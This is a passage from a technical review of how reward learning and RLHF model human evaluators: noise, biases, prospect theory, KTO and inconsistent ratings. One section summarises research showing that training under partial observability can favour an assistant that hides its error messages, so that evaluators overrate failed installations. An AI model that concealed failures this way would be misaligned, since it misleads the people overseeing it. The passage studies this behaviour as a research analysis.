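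P(A ≻ B) = σ(2av) and average decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Boltzmann model with β = 2a. The second combines a and v differently, so choices and times together determine both. Suppose two evaluators each choose A 73% of the time, but one takes four times as long to decide. The slower evaluator must have half the strength of preference and require twice as much evidence. This calculation assumes that both people's evidence is equally noisy and that developers can subtract the time spent reading. Subtracting it would be hard for long chatbot answers, where most of the time goes on reading.

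### How much damage a wrong model can do

People are not exactly Boltzmann-rational for any value of β. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how far a wrong model of a demonstrator can distort the learned reward. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the learned parameters and the true ones.

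Hong and colleagues first show that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person sets a slider between 0 and 1, and a program has to infer whether they want high or low settings. The only recorded choice is 1, so the program infers that they want high settings. In fact they want low settings but are oddly drawn to a tiny range around 1. The range is so narrow that they rarely choose a setting in it, so their behaviour is very close to the assumed model, but the recorded choice falls inside it. Hong and colleagues prove that such a demonstrator exists for any dataset when actions are continuous. They consider the case unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to coincide with exactly the actions in the data.

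This construction does not work for comparisons, which have only two possible answers. A bias that made the wrong answer much more likely would also make the KL divergence for that pair large.

The second result is more reassuring. If the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c, then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

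Halving the divergence therefore lowers the limit on the error itself by about 30%. The condition roughly means that once an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it cannot become more likely again as the parameter rises further. The condition can fail even in simple tasks. In one three-by-three grid, moving up is the best action when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

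The same reasoning applies to comparisons of a single pair whose score gap is unknown. Here c is the lowest slope of the logistic curve over the possible gaps. The multiplier 2/c is about 10 if the gap cannot exceed 1, but about 300 if it can reach 5. A slightly wrong model therefore does much less harm when decisions are close than when they are nearly certain, which fits Xu and Kankanhalli's finding that strong preferences make predictions fragile.

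Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They trained a policy to imitate these people, then changed the assumed model of the player in steps from near-optimal play to the imitation policy. The error in the inferred location of the landing pad fell as the model became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the location was a single number, and many rewards are far more complex.

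### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which false assumptions about a demonstrator still lead to a correct reward, given unlimited data. The learned reward is correct by their weaker standard if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and by their stronger standard if it also ranks all policies in the same order.

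The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. Suppose three actions have values of 3, 2 and 0. With β = 1, the model predicts that a person takes them about 70%, 26% and 4% of the time. If the person actually takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, the program still identifies the best action, but it ranks the worst action above the second best. The model can meet the stronger standard with a wrong β, but not with any other error. The assumption that demonstrators always act optimally meets neither standard unless it is exactly true.

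Skalse and Abate also prove that, for nearly any model of behaviour, a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of the environment removes the guarantee of correct optimal policies. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the model's error that is proportional to the error in the discount factor. The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate require exactly the right policies, while Hong and colleagues only limit how wrong the reward can be, and assume that the right model would identify it. Their limit is very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.8 mistaken for 0.9, it allows a KL divergence of 40.

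Skalse and Abate's theorems cover only demonstrations. Their result about β also holds for comparisons of whole trajectories, provided evaluators otherwise follow the model. Each difference in learned return is then the true difference multiplied by the same constant, so the order of policies does not change.

The more generous result for demonstrations does not carry over to pairwise comparisons. Its equivalent would be that a program finds the best option whenever evaluators choose the better of any two options more than half the time. But the Bradley-Terry model can give the highest score to an option that usually loses to the best one, if that option wins almost every comparison with a third. Demonstrations are different because any action probabilities above zero fit the Boltzmann model for some reward, while most sets of pairwise preference rates do not fit the Bradley-Terry model for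 any scores.

### Planning for every reward that fits

When many rewards fit the data, standard methods pick one and train on it as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose making the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose two rewards fit the data. One gives three actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Training on either reward leads to an action that could be worse than the best one by 1. The third action is not optimal under either reward, but it is only 0.5 worse than the best action under both.

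The range of rewards that fit the evaluators' choices depends on what the developer assumes about β. If 73% of evaluators choose A and β is 1, the gap between A's reward and the alternative's must be 1. If β could be anywhere between 1 and 5, the gap could be between 0.2 and 1, and an estimate of 0.6 would be wrong by at most 0.4. If the developer infers only that A has the higher reward, any positive gap fits.

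In a small experiment, Lazzati and Metelli estimated how strongly a simulated person preferred one driving policy to another. The true difference in return was 0.39. Six demonstrations and comparisons were consistent with any value between −0.62 and 1.02, so they did not determine which policy the person preferred. The program returned the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fitted the data could have led to an error of 1.64.

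The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those under consideration. As Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge, a stricter model of the evaluator reduces the error developers can calculate, but may increase the error they can't. Trusting only the order doesn't avoid this problem, since a single mistaken choice can rule out the true reward. The method therefore suits sparse feedback better than unreliable feedback.

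### Sources that deviate from an ideal evaluator

The 2026 analysis by Shi and colleagues allows evaluators' errors to have any cause, as long as each source's total deviation from an ideal evaluator stays within a limit, ω. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which its current estimate is uncertain, so biased answers have less influence. This limits what the deviations add to the total shortfall to roughly ω.

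A standard algorithm that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased can do much worse, with a shortfall of around ω√K over K episodes. Suppose each source deviates by a total of 10 over 10,000 episodes, an average of a tenth of a percentage point per answer. Ignoring constants, these deviations add about 10 to the shortfall of Shi and colleagues' algorithm, but the standard algorithm's shortfall can reach about 1,000. Adding more sources does not remove this bias. It also does not help the program learn how actions change the environment, because all the sources judge the same trajectories. Developers have to set an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee does not apply if the true value exceeds it.

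ω also does not distinguish harmful deviations from harmless ones. Suppose the ideal evaluator has a β of 1, and every source has the same preferences but a β of 0.5. When the score gap is 1, the sources choose the better option 62% of the time instead of 73%. Over 10,000 such comparisons, ω is about 1,100, and it grows with each episode. The bound therefore allows a large shortfall, even though scores fitted to these sources' choices would rank all policies correctly.

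## Evaluators who err in systematic ways

The Boltzmann model assumes that an evaluator's errors are independent across comparisons, but some errors are systematic. An evaluator who forgets how a clip began, or who can't see part of what the robot did, will err in the same direction every time. Collecting more comparisons from this evaluator only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong reward.

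### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

This damage is hard to measure with real people because researchers don't know what reward a person has in mind. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead wrote programs, which they call teachers, that judge clips by a known reward. One teacher is perfect, and each of the others has a single fault. In the table, G is a clip's partial return and H is its number of steps.

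| Teacher | Rule |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Chooses the clip with the higher G |
| Stoc | Chooses clip 1 with probability σ(G₁ − G₂), so β = 1 |
| Mistake | Makes the Oracle's choice, then reverses it 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both G₁ and G₂ are below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if G₁ and G₂ differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Chooses the clip with the higher Σ 0.9^(H−t) r_t |

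The Myopic teacher gives most weight to the end of a clip, like a viewer who has partly forgotten the beginning. Suppose one ten-step clip earns 5 only on its first step, and another earns 3 only on its last. The first has the higher partial return, but the teacher discounts its reward by a factor of 0.9 for each of the nine later steps, which leaves 0.9⁹ × 5, or about 1.9, so it chooses the second. The thresholds for Skip and Equal are a tenth of the current policy's average return over a clip of that length, so they rise as the policy improves.

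Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on four simulated robot tasks. Both often did poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for PEBBLE, the better method in most tasks. The table shows average returns for the walking robots and success rates for the robot arms.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
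| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake, 10% errors | 749 | – | 93% | – |
| Mistake, 30% errors | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Reversed answers did by far the most damage. With 30% errors, the return on Walker fell by half, although the teacher gave twice as many answers as it did with 10% errors. The Myopic teacher lowered the return on Walker by 13% and did no visible harm elsewhere. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 166 for the Myopic teacher on Walker, so the smaller differences mean little. These tasks give a reward at every step, so the end of a clip is usually a good guide to the rest. Forgetting the beginning of a clip would probably matter more in tasks where one early action decides the outcome.

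Ties and skipped answers seem to have helped, and Lee and colleagues saw the same on Quadruped. This is probably because the Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost identical, and the resulting label is the same as for a clear choice. A tie instead trains the reward model to give the two clips similar scores.

### Filtering out bad labels

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A label is therefore more likely to be wrong if a partly trained reward model gives it a low probability. Cheng and colleagues use this to filter the data.

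Suppose that the loss on correct labels never exceeds ρ. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least e^−ρ, and every wrong answer at most 1 − e^−ρ. The loss on a wrong label must therefore be at least

−ln(1 − e^−ρ) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

With ρ = 0.1, that is about 2.35, so a wide gap separates correct labels from wrong ones. With ρ = 0.69, the loss of a coin flip, there is no gap at all. RIME drops any label whose loss exceeds

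−ln ρ + ρ/2 + k·s

where ρ is now the largest loss among the labels that it trusted at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and k falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term makes the filter lenient at first, when unfamiliar behaviour can make correct labels look surprising. If the loss exceeds 6.9, meaning that the model gave the recorded answer a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and trains on it.

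The filter depends on the reward model's early predictions being reasonable. RIME therefore gives the model a warm start by training it, before any comparisons arrive, to predict a bonus that the robot receives for reaching unfamiliar states.

Averaged across five error rates of up to 30%, RIME raised PEBBLE's return from 692 to 838 on Walker and from 209 to 416 on Quadruped, and its success rate at pressing a button from 50% to 86%. It made no difference on a running robot. On Walker with 30% errors, RIME's filter alone raised the return from 431 to 457 and its warm start alone raised it to 483, but the two together raised it to 741. A much simpler rule, which discards a fixed share of the labels, those with the highest loss, came close to RIME on Quadruped (295 against 301) and the button task (74% against 80%), but not on Walker (572 against 741).

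Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the Hopper robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward that experts had written for the task, though some of these disagreements may have been differences of taste instead of errors. With 100 comparisons, RIME learned consecutive backflips and did significantly better than PEBBLE.

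The filter works on mistakes that look unlike the rest of the data. If nearly every evaluator forgets the beginning of a clip, their answers will agree, and the reward model will learn the error as if it were correct. Labels from the rare evaluator who remembered the beginning will then look surprising. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that real human errors may differ from those simulated in B-Pref and need further study.

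### Biases that reveal more than rational behaviour

If developers know how a person is biased, they can build the bias into the model. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a program could then learn about the person's reward. They studied demonstrations, where a rational person plans with the rule

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′|s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

summing over the possible next states s′. Each bias changes one part of the rule. A short-sighted person has a lower γ or plans only a few steps ahead. An optimist multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(ω × value) and rescales, so with ω = 3.16 they treat an even chance of gaining 1 or nothing as a 96% chance of gaining 1. Other versions replace the maximum with a Boltzmann choice, change how strongly people feel gains and losses, or make people care about the best moment of an experience instead of the total.

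The researchers simulated people with systematic biases in small random environments with 64 possible rewards, then calculated how much probability a program should give the true reward after observing their behaviour. When the program knew the bias, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting in which the person's behaviour revealed more about the reward than a rational person's. Moderately strong optimism was the most informative.

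In one grid world, a distant square is worth 4 and a nearby one is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person walks to the distant square in both cases, so an observer can't infer the nearby square's value from their route. A short-sighted person goes to the nearby square only if it is worth 1, so their route shows its value. Random mistakes can also help, because their frequency shows how strong a preference is.

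The clearest numbers came from a simulation of a driver merging into traffic. The program had four candidate rewards, so assigning equal probability to each would give a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.386.

| How far ahead the driver plans | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the program learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour gave the program about as much information as ruling out two of the four rewards would.

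These benefits disappear if the program has the wrong model. When it assumed that people with other biases were Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases themselves. In the grid world, a short-sighted person may walk to a nearby square because they did not look far enough ahead to see a better one. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby square is worth nearly as much as the better one.

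A rough model of the bias was often enough. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength usually gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so did modelling one form of short-sightedness as another. However, all of these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues offer no practical method for finding out which biases a real person has.

### Habits that persist

If someone has walked to work by route A four days in a row, the Boltzmann model, given the lengths of the routes, still predicts that the slightly shorter route B is more likely on the fifth day, because it assumes that each day's choice is independent of the others.

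Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose that people choose a policy once and then stick to it. The probability of a policy π is proportional to

exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is its expected return. A program starts with these probabilities and updates them as it watches. Suppose B is better by 1, β is 1, and the person has one of three policies: always A, always B, or a coin flip each day. Before the first day, the program gives A a 34% chance. After four days of A, it gives A a 95% chance for the fifth, while the Boltzmann model stays at 27%.

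Real tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that takes a random vector as an extra input, so that each vector produces a different policy. They reward the network for producing policies that score well and differ from one another.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. Their model did almost as well as a network trained on many recordings of human play, although it used less than three minutes of data from the player whose actions it was predicting. It had the advantage of being given the game's reward. They expect the model to help with learning unknown rewards, but they did not test this.

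The standard loss for pairwise comparisons also treats every answer as independent. If one evaluator misreads a certain kind of clip a hundred times, the reward model is trained as if those answers were a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

People who are still learning a task pose a different problem, because their behaviour changes as they improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, an observer can infer from this behaviour only which action the person prefers most in each state, not how they rank the rest.

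### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators can also make predictable mistakes because they lack information. A chatbot that browses the web or runs commands does much of its work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that an evaluator sees observations o, forms a belief B(s|o) about the trajectory s that produced them, and judges the average return under that belief:

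P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β[Σ B(s|o) G(s) − Σ B(s|o′) G(s)])

where G is the true return and the sums run over all possible trajectories. Standard training ignores the belief. If each trajectory always produces the same observations, the reward model learns the apparent return, G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o) G(s′), and the policy learns to maximise that.

One example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages by sending them to a file that discards them. Suppose that hiding an error lowers the true return of a failure, because the failure is then harder to fix. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 75% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 25% chance that it hid an error.

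| What happened | True return | Evaluator sees | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | 5 | Success message | 5 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −3 | Error message | −3 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −4 | Empty log | −1 |
| Assistant did nothing | 0 | Empty log | −1 |

With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time. If half of all installations fail, an assistant that shows its errors averages a return of 1, and one that hides them averages 0.5. But the one that hides them appears to the evaluator to average 2, so training favours it. Training stops favouring it only if the evaluator thinks an empty log means a hidden error more than 75% of the time.

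Lang and colleagues describe two failures, deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than the best policy would. In overjustification, the policy gives up some true return to stop the evaluator from underestimating its results. For example, an assistant might fill the log with needless detail to show that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy with the highest apparent return is not truly optimal, it must show at least one of the two failures.

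If developers know what the evaluator believes, they can include those beliefs in the preference model, and in small experiments this improved the resulting policies. But the evaluator's choices may still leave the reward uncertain. In the example, the choices show only that an empty log is worth −1 on average. That fits returns of 0 for doing nothing and −4 for a hidden failure, but it also fits −2 and +2, which would make hiding a failure better than doing nothing. Other comparisons may or may not show which returns are correct. Developers also have to find out what evaluators believe, which is difficult.

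### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people turn down gambles that would pay off on average. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as what they have now. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, which psychologists call diminishing sensitivity. Losses also weigh more than equal gains, which they call loss aversion. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the standard formula for the value of an outcome z with reference point z₀:

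v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and −λ(z₀ − z)^α for losses

In experiments with money, the median person had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25.

Suppose a robot's manoeuvre is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6, compared with doing nothing. It gains 2 on average. Leaving out diminishing sensitivity, an evaluator who weights losses by 2.25 values it at

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 6 = −1.75

With β = 1, this person chooses the manoeuvre over doing nothing 15% of the time, while a standard model that uses the average predicts 88%. If developers fit a standard model to these choices and already know that the gain is worth 10, the model will estimate the loss as −13.5 instead of −6. The robot would then refuse a manoeuvre with a 55% chance of gaining 10 and a 45% chance of losing 6, even though it gains 2.8 on average.

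Whether this is a mistake depends on whether loss aversion is part of what the evaluator wants. If they would still refuse the manoeuvre after thinking it over, the robot is doing what they want. But the reference point is harder to defend as a goal. If the previous robot always lost 6 and the evaluator has come to expect that, doing nothing counts as a gain of 6, and the manoeuvre gains either 16 or nothing, for an average of 8. The same person now chooses the manoeuvre 88% of the time, so no fixed reward for the two outcomes fits both sets of choices.

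People also misjudge probabilities. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) model this with the formula w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), which gives a 1% chance of a collision a weight of almost 6% when γ is 0.69. They simulated evaluators comparing a robot's possible actions in a crowd, each with 50 possible outcomes. When the evaluators followed prospect theory, a program that estimated their loss aversion and probability weights along with the reward chose better actions than a standard one. The standard program did better when the evaluators used plain averages, because it had fewer quantities to estimate. The researchers have not yet tested the method on people.

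Evaluators in RLHF usually see one outcome per clip or response and never face a gamble. Loss aversion can still widen the gaps between scores, but a developer could not detect it from their choices, because evaluators who feel a bad outcome as 2.25 times worse than it is choose as they would if it really were that bad.

### KTO and Humanline

KTO applies prospect theory to language models. It needs no comparisons, only a label of good or bad for each response. Let R = log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], the same logarithm as in the KL penalty, and let the reference point z₀ be an estimate of the KL divergence between the current policy and the original. The loss is

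λ_D [1 − σ(k(R − z₀))] for a good response

λ_U [1 − σ(k(z₀ − R))] for a bad response

where k sets how quickly the curve levels off. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the logistic function because the power function in prospect theory made training unstable. The weights λ_D and λ_U take the place of λ, and both are 1 by default.

The curve levels off at both ends, so KTO mostly ignores a label that conflicts strongly with the policy. With k = 0.1 and a response labelled good at R − z₀ = −60, the push on the policy is about 1% of its maximum. In DPO, the push from a comparison that conflicts this strongly is almost at its maximum. KTO therefore reduces the influence of conflicting labels gradually, whereas RIME uses a threshold, and KTO may likewise ignore difficult examples with correct labels.

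In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even though the researchers had split the comparisons into separate good and bad responses for KTO. They also trained one of the models with versions of KTO that each changed one feature, and tested the results on school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
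|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, bad responses weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good responses weighted double | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, with DPO's curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts this kind of loss to robots with continuous movements.

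Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, add probability distortion, the part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out. They wanted to explain why online training, on responses generated by the current policy, usually works better than offline training on a fixed collection of responses. They argue that evaluators have an impression of what the model is likely to write, and that online responses match it more closely.

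Humanline makes two changes to an existing objective such as DPO or KTO. Every few steps, it replaces the reference policy π₀ with the policy from the previous step. It also clips the ratio π/π₀ for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss, so a token that has become ten times as likely counts as 4.48 times as likely and no longer affects the update. Common reinforcement learning algorithms already clip this ratio to keep training stable. The researchers prove that such clipping is a limiting case of sampling tokens according to distorted probabilities.

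On instruction-following, models trained online beat a strong model's answers 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained offline. Adding Humanline to offline training closed the gap, and for one algorithm this took less than a sixth as long as online training. Even with Humanline, poor data still gave worse results when it consisted of responses that were very unlikely under the original model.

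### Modelling people or shaping the loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that methods like DPO work partly because they reflect human biases. They define a family of "human-aware" losses, which includes DPO and the usual reinforcement learning objective, and find that two members of the family matched or beat two methods outside it. But the definition requires only a reference point and a value that never falls as the reward rises. A loss can qualify without loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity, so belonging to the family is little evidence that it reflects human biases.

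In the table of KTO variants, giving KTO the same loss curve as DPO removed nearly all of its advantage. This suggests that the advantage came from the shape of KTO's loss, which ignores labels that conflict with the policy. Modelling loss aversion by weighting bad responses twice as heavily as good ones, close to the 2.25 that Kahneman and Tversky measured, lowered both scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good responses equal or slightly greater total weight. They also found that a reinforcement learning objective with fixed rewards of +1 and −1 did as well as DPO on all but the largest model, although it does not model the evaluator's preferences.

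Humanline's results are similar. Most of its improvement came from updating the reference policy, and the clipping that represents distorted probabilities contributed less. Humanline also helped with mathematics, where a program checks the answers and human perception doesn't affect the reward. It let the researchers collect new responses 64 times less often and still reach the same accuracy, 59%. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the model reasons in human language, but more stable training is a simpler explanation.

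KTO's lead over DPO was larger when people judged the responses than when a language model did, a result that favours the psychological account. Both groups of researchers accept that a theory of gambling may not describe how people judge text. A direct test would measure how particular evaluators weigh good and bad responses, then check whether they prefer a model trained with their own weighting to one trained with someone else's.

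## How consistent one evaluator's judgements are

Models of biased evaluators assume that a person has a stable preference underneath the bias. Researchers can check this by asking someone the same question twice, rewording the question, or looking for cycles in their choices among several options. These tests can give different results. For example, someone who follows a fixed rule can repeat every answer and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

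### Cycles in choices between gambles

The best-known evidence of cycles comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), in which people chose between five gambles. Gamble a gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without numbers. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and take the better odds.

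Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices. Five of these cases were statistically significant by Tversky's test, but Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found that only one was. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

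Tversky's published frequencies imply that two answers by the same student to the same pair of gambles agreed about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The gambles had similar average payoffs, between $1.46 and $1.83, so people are probably more consistent when one option is clearly better.

If people vary this much, their majority choices can form a cycle even if they never held cyclical preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a professor who meets a student at whichever of two places is nearer to that day's class. Her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over the term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although her ranking is consistent on any given day.

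Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether people could have had some transitive ranking at every moment, even if the ranking changed. This requires that, for any three options,

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1

The professor passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time would fail, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though their majority choices contain no cycle.

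Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limit, but only one significantly. Among 107 sets of choices from other studies, each pooled across many people, four exceeded it significantly, which is about what chance would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Of the resulting 54 sets of choices, two exceeded the limit significantly, both from the same student. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it detected 77% of violations in simulations.

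This is good evidence that most apparent cycles come from variation over time. But the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit the professor's choices either. Its best fit gives all three places the same score and predicts a 50% chance of each choice in every pair. A reward model could learn her preferences only if its input included the day of the week.

Some cycles seem to reflect nontransitive preferences rather than noise. The working paper *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) used decision times, which tend to be shorter when a preference is stronger, to check whether noise alone could explain why one option was chosen more often. In two existing datasets, preferences were nontransitive in 19% and 14% of the cycles for which the method could determine them. The shares of people or choices affected could be much smaller.

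How often cycles appear also depends on the options. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, used measurements of how each person weighed regret and similarity to design that person's choices, and still found only a few cycles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2016), cycles could be the most common pattern. The lotteries in that study lead to a cycle for anyone who picks whichever option is more likely to pay more. For example, A might pay more than B with probability 2/3, B more than C with probability 2/3, and C more than A with probability 5/9.

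### The same reply, scored twice

Evaluators in RLHF often judge text on questions they have never considered. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF data contain many non-attitudes, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine people's answers.

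Ghafouri and colleagues studied two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026), because in more widely used ones the same person rarely judges the same output twice. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies during conversations. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain ratings rather than pairwise choices, so they are indirect evidence about comparisons. Someone in a generous mood might score two replies 15 points higher than usual and still prefer the same one.

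Researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median person's rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Neither percentage of inconsistent pairs measures only inconsistent judgement. In PRISM, nearly all the inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of the 136 had identical replies. In the rest, the person may have liked one reply better. An appendix also gives a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, apparently from a much larger set of 43,933 pairs. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs contained prompts that the researchers thought deserved different scores.

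For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM data to 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to the same reply from the same chatbot to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by up to 90. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers sorted the cases by likely cause.

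| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct answer about geocaching: 89 and 15 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

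These cases do not show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for having different scores. The causes given for the differences are also the researchers' interpretations. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of any preference someone might have about them. But the same greeting could seem better or worse depending on the rest of the conversation.

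### The same request in other words

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test the effect of wording. They found seven pairs of similar prompts, and one researcher judged that the prompts in three of these pairs made the same request in different words.

| Request | People whose scores differed by more than 30 | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
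|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find weaknesses | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Across the three requests, 29% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave the reactor requests scores of 100 and 0. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but in 8% of cases people rated the one meant to be less harmful at least 15 points higher.

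Large individual swings do not always matter, because they can cancel out in the average. More than a fifth of people changed their score for the app request by over 30 points, but in both directions, so the averages differed by only about 1 point. For the reactor request, the changes mostly went one way and moved the average by 15 points. Collecting more ratings would not remove that difference. It may partly reflect the content, though, since the first prompt is a request for a rapid increase in reactivity and the second is a request for maximum power output, which sounds less like sabotage.

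In a separate survey of 15 people, wording had a significant effect in one of two pairs. That is too small a sample to say much about how common such effects are.

### Dropping inconsistent evaluators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent evaluators change the overall verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

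inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings

A value near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. Most people scored below 1. The more consistent half, those below the median, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. The researchers drew groups of five evaluators for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent evaluators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

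The appendix suggests a figure lower than 18.6%. It reports 17 flipped verdicts when only the more consistent half judged, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%, and only the sum of the two counts (28, or 18.7%) comes close to 18.6%.

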